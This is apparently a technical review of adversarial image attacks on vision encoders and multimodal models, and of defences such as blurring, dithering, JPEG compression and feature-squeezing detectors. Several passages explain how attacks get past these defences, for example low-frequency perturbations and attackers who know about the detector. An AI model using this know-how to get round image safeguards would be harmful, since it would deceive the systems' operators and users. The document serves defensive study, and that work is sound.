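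They also found that convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the picture, were vulnerable mainly at middle and high frequencies, while vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches, were vulnerable mainly at low and middle ones. This fits poorly with the CLIP result, since the CLIP model that Nie and colleagues used by default is a vision transformer. The two papers used different training methods, pictures and budgets, and neither shows which of these explains the difference between their results.

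#### What "low" and "high" mean

Part of the disagreement is over wording. Yin and colleagues found that the perturbations for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network were spread evenly over all frequencies, and called them "more high-frequency" only by comparison with natural images. Blurring still removes most of an evenly spread perturbation. Only about 20% of the possible waves in a picture have frequencies below 0.25 cycles per pixel, because there are many more combinations of horizontal and vertical frequency above that level. A blur with σ = 1 removes about 92% of such a perturbation's energy and cuts the typical size of the change to 28% of the original.

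Maiya and colleagues also define "low" frequencies broadly. They order the 64 frequencies of an 8×8 pixel block from coarse to fine, in the usual zigzag, and call the first 33 low. These include horizontal patterns of up to about 0.44 cycles per pixel, and a blur with σ = 1 leaves only about 2% of a pattern at that upper limit. A perturbation could therefore count as low-frequency in their experiments and still largely disappear under a mild blur.

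*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) reaches a similar middle position using wavelets, which repeatedly split a picture into a coarse and a fine part. Across four networks and three picture collections, the adversarial changes fell mainly in the finer part of the coarse band. None of the wavelets tried could completely separate these changes from the picture, which suggests that any filter strong enough to remove them all will also remove some of the content.

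Findings differ even after allowing for definitions. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that perturbations for a network biased towards low frequencies were themselves lower in frequency, so their frequency depends on the model as well as the images. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), a standard vision transformer for ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, and strongly on middle ones. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations for adversarially trained models resembled natural images, with most of their energy at low frequencies. Blurring should therefore help less when the encoder has been adversarially trained.

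The attacker's budget also affects the pattern. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) trained networks to produce one fixed perturbation that would fool a classifier on most pictures. With an L2 budget, the perturbation contained a recognisable bird-like shape in one corner. With an L-infinity budget, it changed each pixel by the maximum allowed. The target classifier and generating network also differed between the two cases, so they illustrate the budget's effect but don't isolate it.

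PGD's sign step gives a mathematical reason to expect such a difference. Under an L-infinity budget, it turns a smooth wave into a square one with sharp edges, and about 19% of a square wave's energy lies at higher frequencies than the original wave. Maiya and colleagues note this effect in their own attacks. Some of the fine detail in a measured perturbation may therefore be a by-product of the sign step, and blurring it away would weaken the attack less than the spectrum suggests.

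### Does the attack depend on exact pixel positions?

Belousov and colleagues found that flipping images horizontally restored nearly all of the search performance that DINOv2 had lost to PGD. A flip removes no detail, because the mirrored picture contains waves of the same frequencies and heights as before. Removing fine detail is therefore not the only way to undo an attack.

The linear account can also explain this. Thousands of tiny pixel changes produce a large shift in the encoder's output only because each is matched to the encoder's sensitivities, so their effects add up. An encoder may treat a mirrored tower much like the original but respond differently to the tiny changes once they are mirrored too. Their effects then partly cancel.

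Small rotations seem to have a similar effect. *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) describes a picture of a Labrador that a classifier took for a tennis ball after an attack. Rotating the picture by one degree restored the correct answer. But this test is less clean than a flip, because such a small rotation requires interpolating between pixels, which blurs the picture slightly.

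Small movements also affect fine patterns more than coarse ones. Moving a wave with a frequency of 0.5 cycles per pixel by one pixel puts every peak where there was a trough. The same movement reduces the wave's correlation with the original to zero at 0.25 cycles per pixel, but only to 0.95 at 0.05. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a one-degree rotation moves the edges by about two pixels, enough to disrupt a fine pattern but not a coarse one. The two explanations therefore often predict the same result.

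#### Not every disturbance is enough

Adversarial changes are robust enough to survive some disturbances. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) tested several transformations and counted how many attacks each one undid. Changes in brightness and contrast, which can alter every pixel, undid fewer than 5% of attacks made with two of its three methods and fewer than 20% with the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, but none of them undid every attack.

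Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, found that a little random noise moved the embeddings of attacked pictures less than those of clean ones. Only stronger noise dislodged the attacked embeddings. The researchers call this "false stability" and contrast it with an earlier finding that attacked pictures were more vulnerable to small noise.

Random noise n adds a third term, Jn, to the linear formula but leaves the attacker's term Jδ intact. Because the noise is random, its effects on the embedding mostly cancel out. Blurring and flipping change δ itself, so an attack can work despite random noise and still fail when a blur weakens the pattern or a flip moves it.

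An attack's fine tuning to one exact picture does play some part. In the 2016 experiments, single-step attacks survived transformations best, and those from an iterative method that aimed for the least likely class survived worst. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that attacks designed to tolerate random noise also survived rotation, blur and JPEG compression much better than ordinary attacks, although the optimisation had not included any of those transformations. An attack less closely fitted to one exact picture thus seems to be sturdier in general. However, averaging over noisy copies may also smooth the perturbation, in which case frequency would be part of the reason these attacks survive.

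### What should happen to a low-frequency attack?

The explanations make different predictions for an attack that uses only coarse patterns:

- If blurring works by removing fine detail, the attack should survive. At 0.05 cycles per pixel, a blur with σ = 1 leaves 95% of it.
- If any disturbance is enough, blurring should spoil this attack like any other.
- If the pattern has to line up with the encoder's sensitivities, a mild blur or a small shift should do little, but a flip could still break the attack, because it moves coarse patterns a long way.

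*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) reports an experiment that comes close to deciding between them. It used the four best defences from a 2017 competition, each of which processed the picture before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. One used a trained noise remover, another randomly resized and padded the picture, and a third sheared, shifted, zoomed and rotated it. The last used median smoothing, which is similar to blurring but replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood.

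The attacker did not know about the defence, so it computed the perturbations using the classifier alone. In the main comparison, Sharma and colleagues kept only the lowest 128 of 299 frequency steps in each direction, which limits the perturbation to about 0.21 cycles per pixel along either axis. They also tried attacks restricted to middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies.

Low-frequency perturbations got through the four defences far more often than unrestricted ones, and the defences gave the classifier almost no extra protection against them. Against the competition winner, the low-frequency attack succeeded as often as it did without preprocessing. Perturbations restricted to other frequencies were less effective, so the advantage didn't come merely from restricting the frequencies.

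This fits the first prediction and contradicts the second. It is also consistent with the alignment account for small movements, since the defence that shifted and rotated pictures did little against coarse patterns, but the experiment did not include a flip. The classifier had also been adversarially trained, which may have left it relatively more exposed at low frequencies. On an ordinary, undefended network, the low-frequency attack was weaker than the unrestricted one.

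How much harder a low-frequency attack is than a high-frequency one depends on the encoder and the budget. For CLIP, Nie and colleagues needed a budget of about 16/255 at low frequencies to match the damage of 2/255 at high frequencies, and the larger change left visible waves. Sharma and colleagues also found low-frequency changes visible at 16/255. But *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) attacked a vision-language model with a budget of 8/255, and the low-frequency version succeeded on 79% of 400 pictures. High-frequency and unrestricted attacks were also highly effective, so an attacker could choose either band at that budget.

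Attackers may not need to filter their perturbations. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes an image's compressed representation in an autoencoder, and the decoder turns the result back into an image. The resulting perturbations lie close to zero frequency because the decoder tends to produce smooth, structured changes, so a mild blur should have little effect on them.

Having to make visible changes may not stop a forger either. In the 2019 image-search attack, the changes made without a size penalty were typically twice as large as those the low-frequency attack on CLIP needed. The CLIP attack only had to disrupt the embedding, and matching a chosen target may require larger changes. But a forger who already accepts visible changes could make them coarse enough to survive a blur.

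## How much does a fixed transformation recover, and what does it cost?

A fixed transformation alters every picture that enters a system, including clean ones, which usually make up nearly all of the traffic. An operator therefore has to weigh the performance the transformation restores on attacked pictures against the performance it takes away on clean ones. For blurring, the best evidence on both comes from the 2026 experiments by Belousov and colleagues on frozen encoders. Blurring restored most of the performance lost to the attacks on some tasks, but how much it reduced performance on clean pictures varied a lot from task to task.

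### Earlier transformations

Early measurements often covered only the recovery. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* introduced the destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that a transformation T undoes:

$$d=\frac{\sum_k C(x_k)\,\bar{C}(x'_k)\,C(T(x'_k))}{\sum_k C(x_k)\,\bar{C}(x'_k)}$$

C is 1 if the classifier recognises a picture correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and C̄ is the reverse. The sums run over clean pictures x and their attacked versions x′. Suppose a classifier recognises 800 of 1,000 clean pictures, an attack spoils 600 of those, and blurring makes 150 of the 600 recognisable again. The destruction rate is then 150/600, or 25%. The formula doesn't count clean pictures that the blur itself spoils.

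In the 2016 tests, blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the attacks made with iterative methods at a budget of 16/255. Narrow blurs are much less effective. Poursaeed and colleagues tested an iterative attack with the same budget and found that blurs with widths σ of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25 pixels undid 0%, 0.5%, 8% and 23% of the attacks, respectively. The widest of these blurs undid only 8% of the attacks generated by their own networks.

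Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared five other transformations:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. With 3 bits there are 8 levels, about 36 brightness steps apart. A change of 3 steps usually disappears in the rounding, but about one time in twelve it tips the value over to the next level and becomes a change of 36.
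- JPEG compression splits the picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of waves, and generally rounds the fine waves more coarsely than the broad ones.
- Total-variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and looks for the simplest picture that fits them. "Simplest" means that the differences between neighbouring pixels add up to as little as possible. This flattens small ripples but can keep a sharp edge, because a rise from 100 to 200 adds the same amount whether it takes one pixel or ten.
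- Quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of 5×5 pixels, choosing similar ones from a store of a million clean patches.
- Cropping takes 30 random pieces of the picture, enlarges each, and averages the classifier's predictions.

Guo and colleagues applied image transformations to the inputs of an ImageNet classifier that they had not retrained, and tested them against attackers who did not know about the defence. The classifier recognised 40–60% of attacked pictures with cropping and 30–40% with total-variation minimisation or quilting, compared with 76% of clean pictures without a defence. Quilting's accuracy on attacked pictures changed little as the attacks got stronger, but quilting severely reduced accuracy on clean pictures. Guo and colleagues suspected that cropping did best partly because the classifier had been trained on random crops. If so, the ranking of transformations may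 differ between encoders, depending on the images used to train them.

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used a gentler transformation, enlarging each 299-pixel picture by a random amount of up to 31 pixels and placing it at a random position in a black 331-pixel frame. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. Against two iterative attacks, the transformation raised the accuracy of ordinary classifiers from about 0% to 97–98%. Against a single-step attack with a budget of 10/255, one of these classifiers improved only from 33% to 52%.

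The near-perfect recovery is less impressive than it looks, because both iterative attacks sought the smallest change that would fool the classifier. Such a change barely crosses the classifier's decision boundary, so a small disturbance can push the picture back. PGD with a fixed budget instead pushes the picture as far past the boundary as the budget allows. Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency attack later got through four defences, including this resizing defence combined with an adversarially trained classifier.

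*Feature Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) redesigned JPEG's rounding step to suit neural networks. The method raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 20% to 90%, lowered it on clean ones by at most 1%, and ran about 259 times as fast as earlier transformations.

### Blurring in front of a frozen encoder

Belousov and colleagues ran most of their tests on the smallest version of DINOv2, which has 21 million weights. Every attack ran for 50 steps with a budget of 3/255. Besides PGD, they used two stronger attacks, MI-FGSM and SIA. MI-FGSM carries part of each step's gradient over to the next, which makes the direction of its updates more stable. SIA, the structure invariant attack, makes several copies of the image at each step, randomly transforms blocks of each copy, and averages the gradients. Its perturbations should therefore survive transformations such as flipping, rotation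 and resizing.

The table gives results, in percent, against oblivious attackers. The blur has σ = 3. "Strong diffusion" adds heavy noise to the picture, then removes the noise with a pretrained diffusion model. The last row combines the blur with dithering, a kind of rounding explained below.

| Defence | Classification, clean | PGD | SIA | Retrieval, clean | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
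| None | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 84.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Blur | 90.8 | 88.6 | 69.7 | 82.1 | 81.6 | 75.1 |
| JPEG | 94.6 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 12.8 |
| Horizontal flip | 94.8 | 31.5 | 1.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 | 4.0 |
| Strong diffusion | 80.6 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 62.0 | 64.6 | 58.2 |
| Dithering (3 levels) and blur | 90.8 | 89.0 | 79.6 | 77.1 | 75.7 | 71.7 |

Blurring alone raised classification accuracy from 0% to 88.6% under PGD and from 0.4% to 69.7% under SIA. It also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 4.1 points, which accounts for 4.1 of the 6.3 points it failed to recover under PGD. Strong diffusion gave nearly the same accuracy whatever the attack, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 14 points.

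JPEG compression and flipping had almost no downside, but both collapsed under SIA. This is expected for flipping, because SIA includes flips among its random transformations. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, lists the others as resizing, shifts, half-turn rotations, scaling, noise and randomly dropped values. Blurring isn't on the list, which may explain part of the blur's lead, but it can't explain all of it, because JPEG compression isn't on the list either.

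A Wiener filter, which smooths flat areas more than busy ones, was a compromise between clean accuracy and protection. With it, classification accuracy was 92.9% on clean pictures, 74.3% under PGD and 32.5% under SIA. However, a larger loss of clean accuracy doesn't guarantee better protection. Rotating the pictures lowered clean accuracy by 12 points, and accuracy under SIA was 3.9%.

### What blurring costs on clean pictures

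Classification accuracy fell by about four points, which nearly doubled the error rate, from 5.1% to 9.2%. Performance on segmentation, which labels every pixel by object type, fell from 79.3% to 71.2%. The typical error in depth estimation grew by about a quarter.

Performance fell more for PaliGemma, the model that answers questions about pictures. Its caption score, which measures how well captions match the objects and relations that people describe, fell from 24.9 to 18.8. Its accuracy on questions with numerical answers, mostly counting questions, fell from 72.7% to 56.9%.

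Counting probably suffers because it depends on narrow gaps between objects. With this blur, a one-pixel gap between two birds keeps about 15% of its contrast, and a three-pixel gap keeps about 44%. PaliGemma receives images only 224 pixels wide, so the birds in a distant flock can easily blur together. One large bird is still recognisable from its outline, which may be why classification holds up better.

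Greyscale conversion helps check this explanation because it removes colour but keeps fine detail. It lowered scores on counting questions by 4.7 points, compared with 15.8 for the blur. On questions with open answers, some of which ask about colour, greyscale lowered scores more than the blur did (12.7 points versus 10.2).

Whether blurring is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If it loses a points on clean pictures and gains g points on attacked ones, it raises average performance only when the share of attacked pictures is above

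$$\frac{a}{a+g}$$

The last column of this table gives that break-even share, calculated from Belousov and colleagues' scores under SIA.

| Task | Clean | Clean, blurred | SIA | SIA, blurred | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 84.5 | 82.1 | 0.6 | 75.1 | 3% |
| Classification | 94.9 | 90.8 | 0.4 | 69.7 | 6% |
| Segmentation | 79.3 | 71.2 | 21.3 | 57.5 | 18% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 95.9 | 91.0 | 71.0 | 87.9 | 23% |
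| Open questions | 77.1 | 66.9 | 32.7 | 61.5 | 26% |
| Captions | 24.9 | 18.8 | 5.8 | 16.5 | 36% |
| Counting questions | 72.7 | 56.9 | 32.4 | 52.1 | 45% |

PGD damages PaliGemma less than SIA does, so blurring has less to recover, and the break-even share for counting rises to 72%. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. An operator who checks identity documents might accept many ordinary mistakes to prevent one caused by an attack, while a service that captions holiday photographs has little reason to blur every image.

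Blurring also changes the embeddings of clean images. In *Beyond Classification*, the average similarity between the embeddings of a clean photograph and its processed version was 0.88 for blurring and 0.98 for JPEG compression. The 2022 and 2023 blurring experiments in semantic communication had no such baseline.

### How wide should the blur be?

The blur in the 2026 experiments was weaker than the stated σ of 3 suggests. Belousov and colleagues used a 9×9-pixel kernel (the grid of weights for the average), which extends only four pixels in each direction. A Gaussian with σ = 3 has about 13% of its weight beyond that. Software normally cuts this part off and scales up the rest, which leaves weights with a standard deviation of about 2.2 pixels.

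| Cycles per pixel | Pattern left by the 9×9 kernel | Pattern left by a full Gaussian, σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 78% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 3% | almost none |

Anyone who copies "σ = 3" with a larger kernel will therefore get a stronger blur, and probably a higher cost on clean pictures.

Kernel size alone is no better a guide to a blur's effect. *Beyond Classification* used a 13×13 kernel, but the blur lowered classification scores by only 0.4 points and did not lower retrieval scores, so its σ was presumably well below 3. The paper tested the blur only on clean images, so it doesn't show how much protection the blur would have given against attacks.

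In *Blurring Fools the Network*, Zhao and Li (2020) used blurring itself as an attack. Blurring with a 9×9 kernel and σ = 10 changed 97–98% of the predictions of three ImageNet classifiers. This kernel is nearly a plain average over the square, so its effective standard deviation is about 2.5 pixels. With a 3×3 kernel, the two networks they compared had error rates between 44% and 48%.

DINOv2, by contrast, lost four points to a slightly narrower blur. The tests weren't equally hard, though. Zhao and Li used 250 pictures from five classes, and their classifiers chose among 1,000 answers, while DINOv2 chose among 20. Still, an operator can't assume that a blur width safe for one encoder will be safe for another.

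The effect of a blur also depends on the size of the picture. A blur of 2.2 pixels in a 224-pixel picture is equivalent to one of about 10 pixels in a 1,024-pixel picture. If an operator blurs a large photograph by 2.2 pixels and the system then shrinks it to 224 pixels, the blur adds little to the effect of the shrinking.

The best blur width also depends on the task. When Belousov and colleagues tuned the blur specifically for retrieval, combined with three-level dithering, instead of using one setting for all tasks, the clean score rose from 77.1% to 85.7% and the score under SIA rose from 71.7% to 77.3%. They do not report results for a range of widths with blurring alone, which operators would most want to see.

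### Dithering before the blur

Floyd–Steinberg dithering, a technique from printing, rounds colours to a few levels while roughly preserving the average colour of each small area. The algorithm goes through the picture row by row, rounds each value to the nearest level, and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels it has not yet reached. With three levels (0, 127.5 and 255), a flat grey area with a value of 100 becomes a speckled pattern with about 78% of the pixels at 127.5 and 22% at 0.

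With this transformation, an attacker's change of three brightness steps affects which pixels turn black, and rounding errors spread the effect to later pixels. This scrambles the fine pattern the attacker calculated. Blurring the result smooths out the speckle, which would otherwise disrupt some encoders.

Dithering, which spreads the rounding errors, worked better than ordinary rounding in classification. With three levels, ordinary rounding gave 85.9% accuracy on clean pictures and 65.7% under SIA, while dithering gave 91.7% and 75.2%. With 20 levels, however, dithering left the attack almost intact, with 7.9% accuracy under PGD, and adding the blur only brought the results to about the level of blurring alone.

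For classification, dithering to three levels before blurring made little difference under PGD but gained ten points under SIA, with no further loss on clean images. For retrieval, the combination did worse than blurring alone, both on clean images and under attack.

PaliGemma often did better with dithering without blur. On counting questions, it scored 66.0% on clean pictures and 55.7% under SIA with four-level dithering, compared with 56.9% and 52.1% with blurring alone. An operator whose users ask about small details would probably do better without the blur.

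#### When the blur hurt the largest encoder

Belousov and colleagues also tested retrieval on a DINOv2 model with 300 million weights. With three-level dithering alone, the model scored 88.9% under SIA, about the same as its score on clean images without a defence. Adding the blur lowered the score under SIA to 83.2%.

They suggest that larger encoders tolerate the speckle, so a blur has little to repair and mainly removes useful detail. The claim about tolerance fits their results, since three-level dithering lowered clean retrieval by 7.3 points for the smallest encoder but only 0.3 for the largest. The claim about lost detail is less convincing, because a blur that removes useful detail should also hurt retrieval on clean pictures and under PGD. Instead, the blur slightly raised the score from 88.6% to 89.4% on clean pictures and from 88.9% to 89.2% under PGD.

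Another possibility is that the speckle hides what is left of the attack. Dithering roughly preserves local averages, so the coarse part of a perturbation survives. Blurring removes the speckle and exposes that part again. SIA's perturbations withstand blurring better than those of the other two attacks, which would explain why the harm was largest under SIA, while under MI-FGSM blurring lowered performance by less than one point. The experiments do not test either explanation, and they cover only one task for this encoder.

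### What did the "informed" attacker know?

All the results so far come from attackers who ignored the defence. Belousov and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the dithering. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a small change usually leaves the rounded value the same. The attacker therefore uses a straight-through estimator, dithering the picture when computing the encoder's output but computing the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. The researchers tested five different numbers of rounding levels, with the attacker dithering either at every step or with a probability of one half, and reported the worst result for the defender.

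Under this version of SIA, classification accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 77.3% for three-level dithering with blur, but from 55.4% to 45.9% for four-level dithering without blur. Belousov and colleagues conclude that the blur provides a second defence.

The test doesn't support this conclusion for an attacker who knows about the blur. As described in the paper and its supplement, the attacker dithers the picture and then runs the original attack without simulating the blur, so the gradient never passes through it. Tolias and colleagues had already shown with their 2019 attack that including it would be easy.

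The result for blurring alone is the clearest example of the problem, because the "informed" attacker prepares for dithering and ignores the blur, which is the only transformation the defender uses. Accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, but this doesn't measure how well blurring would work against an attacker who expects it.

The attack on the dithering also seems to have been weak. When the attacker dithered at every step, even the undefended encoder kept an accuracy of 91.6%, so the attack had almost stopped working. An attacker who simulated the defender's three levels exactly left an accuracy of at least 81.0%, compared with 79.6% for the oblivious attacker, even though knowing the defence shouldn't make an attack weaker. The straight-through gradients were probably poor, and a better attack could do more damage.

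### Larger budgets and commercial models

A budget of 3/255 is small, and simple transformations achieve much less against larger changes. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) attacked six commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with a budget of 16/255. The researchers had no access to the models' internals, so they built each forgery on openly available encoders. An attack counted as successful if another language model judged the commercial model's descriptions of the forgery and the target image to be similar enough.

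| Defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 80.3% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 77.8% |
| Total-variation minimisation | 73.7% |
| Median filter, 3×3 | 60.5% |

The median filter is the closest of these to a blur, and it did about as well as two learned purification methods, which left attack success rates of 61.8% and 58.7%. Jia and colleagues didn't test Gaussian blurring or report how the filters affected results on clean pictures. They also counted an attack as failed if the description no longer matched the target, even though the model may still have described the carrier wrongly.

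The same median filter worked better against an older attack, reducing its success rate from 63.8% to 34.3%. It stopped nearly half of the older attack's successes but less than a third of the newer attack's, even though neither attacker had prepared for the filter.

Filters can do even less when the attacker has no limit on pixel changes and makes changes that look like part of the scene. A filter mild enough to preserve the scene tends to preserve these changes too. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a diffusion model to make such changes in attacks on two models that control robots from camera pictures. After JPEG compression at quality 10, which visibly degrades a picture, the attack succeeded 90% of the time against one model and 100% against the other. The corresponding rates without an attack were 23% and 14%. Rounding the colours or adding noise left the attack's success rate at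 98–100%.

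## Can the effect of blurring be used to detect an attack?

An operator could look for attacks by blurring a copy of each picture and comparing its embedding with the original's. A blur usually moves an attacked picture's embedding further than a clean one's, so the operator would raise an alarm if the difference were too large. Pictures that pass would go through the system unblurred, which avoids the drop in performance that blurring causes on clean pictures.

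With h for the encoder, B for the blur and τ for a threshold that the operator chooses, the rule is to flag a picture x if

$$\cos\big(h(x),\,h(Bx)\big)<\tau$$

If τ is 0.6, a picture whose two embeddings have a similarity of 0.9 passes, and one with a similarity of 0.3 triggers an alarm. Running the encoder twice for each picture takes most of the computation.

Blurring can reveal an attack without undoing it, because detection only requires the blur to move the embedding noticeably in some direction, while undoing the attack requires bringing it back close to the clean embedding. Both uses fail when the attacker's pattern survives the blur, as coarse patterns tend to.

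In the 2022 demonstration, Du and colleagues instead compared the blurred forgery (the baseball player) with the blurred mountain. That requires the target image, which a defender may not have. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how well the detector would have worked. The forgery's embedding was about 9 degrees from the mountain's before blurring and 39 degrees after. If blurring left the mountain's embedding in place, the forgery's must have moved by 30 to 48 degrees, which gives a similarity of 0.67 to 0.87 between the forgery and its own blurred copy. Clean photographs averaged 0.88 in one of Belousov and colleagues' experiments, which used a different encoder and blur, so it isn't clear that a detector would have caught the forgery.

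### Feature squeezing

The idea comes from work on classifiers. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used transformations that "squeeze" unnecessary detail out of a picture. They rounded colours to fewer levels, applied a median filter, and averaged similar patches from a wider area (non-local means). The classifier g processes the original x and each squeezed copy x_i, and gives a probability for every class. The score is the largest difference between the original's probabilities and those of any copy:

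$$\text{score}(x)=\max_i\|g(x)-g(x_i)\|_1$$

If the classifier gives 90% cat and 10% dog for the original but 20% cat and 80% dog for a squeezed copy, each probability changes by 0.7, so the score is 1.4 out of a possible 2. Taking the maximum score across transformations helps because different transformations expose different attacks. But an unattacked picture is then also scored by whichever transformation changes the classifier's output most.

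Xu and colleagues used only clean images to set the threshold, so that no more than 5% of them exceeded it. They then tested the detector on other images, against attackers who did not know about the detector.

| Pictures | Threshold | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.21 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

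Squeezing hardly changes the classifier's output for an unaltered digit, so even a tiny difference is suspicious. Attacks on photographs are harder to detect, and on ImageNet the change from cat to dog in the example would only just trigger an alarm.

Some attacks were also much harder to detect than the averages suggest. On ImageNet, the detector caught nearly every example of some attacks, but only 64% of those from the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, and 43% of those from a single-step attack. The budgets for these two were only about 1/255 and 2/255. The detector also caught fewer attacks when it was set to raise fewer false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1.28% on CIFAR-10, it found 62% of successful attacks.

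He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the detector against an attacker who knew about it. For every correctly classified picture they tried from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found a slightly altered version that fooled both the classifier and the detector. The altered CIFAR-10 pictures scored 0.17 on average, below the 0.23 of the unaltered originals, so a stricter threshold would not have helped.

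Xu and colleagues replied that the same attack succeeded only 68% of the time against their digit classifier, for which they used a much lower threshold. With changes capped at 0.3 of the brightness range, it succeeded at most 1% of the time. Choosing the rounding cut-off at random reduced the success rate from 68% to 17%, but an attacker who prepared for several cut-offs raised it to 47%. They ran these tests only on digits, not on colour photographs. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported that existing attacks could get past the combined detector at stronger settings.

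Other detectors have fared similarly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten and found ways past them. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting an attack is closely linked to classifying the attacked picture correctly, though many people had hoped detection would be easier. Given a detector robust to changes of size ε, one can construct a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, although it would be too inefficient to use. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed results would imply a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, so those claims were probably too optimistic.

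### How far do attacked embeddings move?

Feature squeezing compares a classifier's predictions, but the rule at the start of this section compares embeddings. Two papers report measurements of embeddings from ImageBind, an encoder that places pictures, text and sound in one shared space.

*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) tested 100 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The similarity between a picture and its blurred copy averaged 0.75 for clean pictures and 0.21 for attacked ones, with standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.07. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold of 0.60 would flag 5% of the clean pictures and practically all of the attacked ones.

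The same paper tested attacks built to survive JPEG compression. Their similarity under blurring rose to 0.64, even though they were not designed to survive blurring. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the 0.60 threshold would catch only about 31% of them, and a threshold that flags only 1% of clean pictures would catch 12%. These attacks were less effective, however, as their similarity to the target fell from 0.77 to 0.36 and their success rate in classification fell from 100% to 72%.

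Flipping the image would have been a better test than blurring for the JPEG-resistant forgeries on a second encoder, AudioCLIP. Clean pictures had a similarity of 0.97 to their mirror images, while these forgeries had a similarity of 0.71, with little overlap between the two groups. An attacker who expected the flip could prepare for that as well.

In *GapAttack*, Sawai and Zhou (2026) repeated the measurement with 100 pictures from a newer ImageNet test set and a larger budget of 32/255. They compared two attacks that pull a picture's embedding towards the embedding of a target text. The simpler attack only increases the similarity to the text, while GapAttack also controls where the embedding lies relative to the separate regions that pictures and texts usually occupy. The table gives the average similarity between a picture and its transformed copy, with both attacks stopped at a similarity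 of 0.7 to the target text.

| Transformation | Clean | Simpler attack | GapAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Perspective change | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Rotation, shift and shear | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Colour changes | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Mirroring | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The blur used a 5×5 kernel with σ = 1.5 pixels, but cutting the kernel off at that size reduces its effective σ to about 1.2 pixels. Even this mild blur moved both kinds of attacked embedding a long way.

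GapAttack was the more stable of the two attacks at every level of target similarity where Sawai and Zhou could compare them. They had not optimised either attack to survive the transformations, yet GapAttack's objective, chosen for a different purpose, raised the similarity under blurring from 0.19 to 0.30. This is still far below the clean average, but it suggests that an attacker who optimised for surviving blurring could get much closer.

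The JPEG results suggest that compression might help detect some attacks it fails to undo. Across five levels of target similarity, compression cut GapAttack's average success at producing the wrong caption from 45% to 23%. At the highest of those levels, it moved the average attacked embedding far more than the average clean one (similarity of 0.50 versus 0.93), a difference a detector might use. However, the attacks that survive compression may be the ones whose embeddings moved least, and the averages don't show whether they are.

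### How often would an alarm be right?

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 picture in 10,000 is adversarial, and the detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of clean pictures. Out of a million pictures, it flags 99 of the 100 adversarial ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged pictures, or about 1%, are adversarial.

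In general, if a share p of pictures is adversarial, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

On ImageNet, feature squeezing detected 85.9% of attacks (d) and wrongly flagged 8.3% of unattacked pictures (f). At the same rate of attacks, about one in 970 of its alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, even a detector that catches 99% of attacks could flag no more than about one in 10,000 unattacked pictures.

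This rules out automatically rejecting every flagged picture in most services, but an alarm can still be useful if the response to a false alarm does little harm. In the example, an operator could send the flagged 1% of pictures to a slower check, where attacks would be nearly 100 times as common as in the full stream. Or the operator could use the blurred copy for flagged pictures only. Belousov and colleagues found that blurring every picture lowered classification accuracy on clean pictures by about four points. Blurring 1% of the clean pictures can lower it by at most one point, because the answers for the other 99% stay the same.

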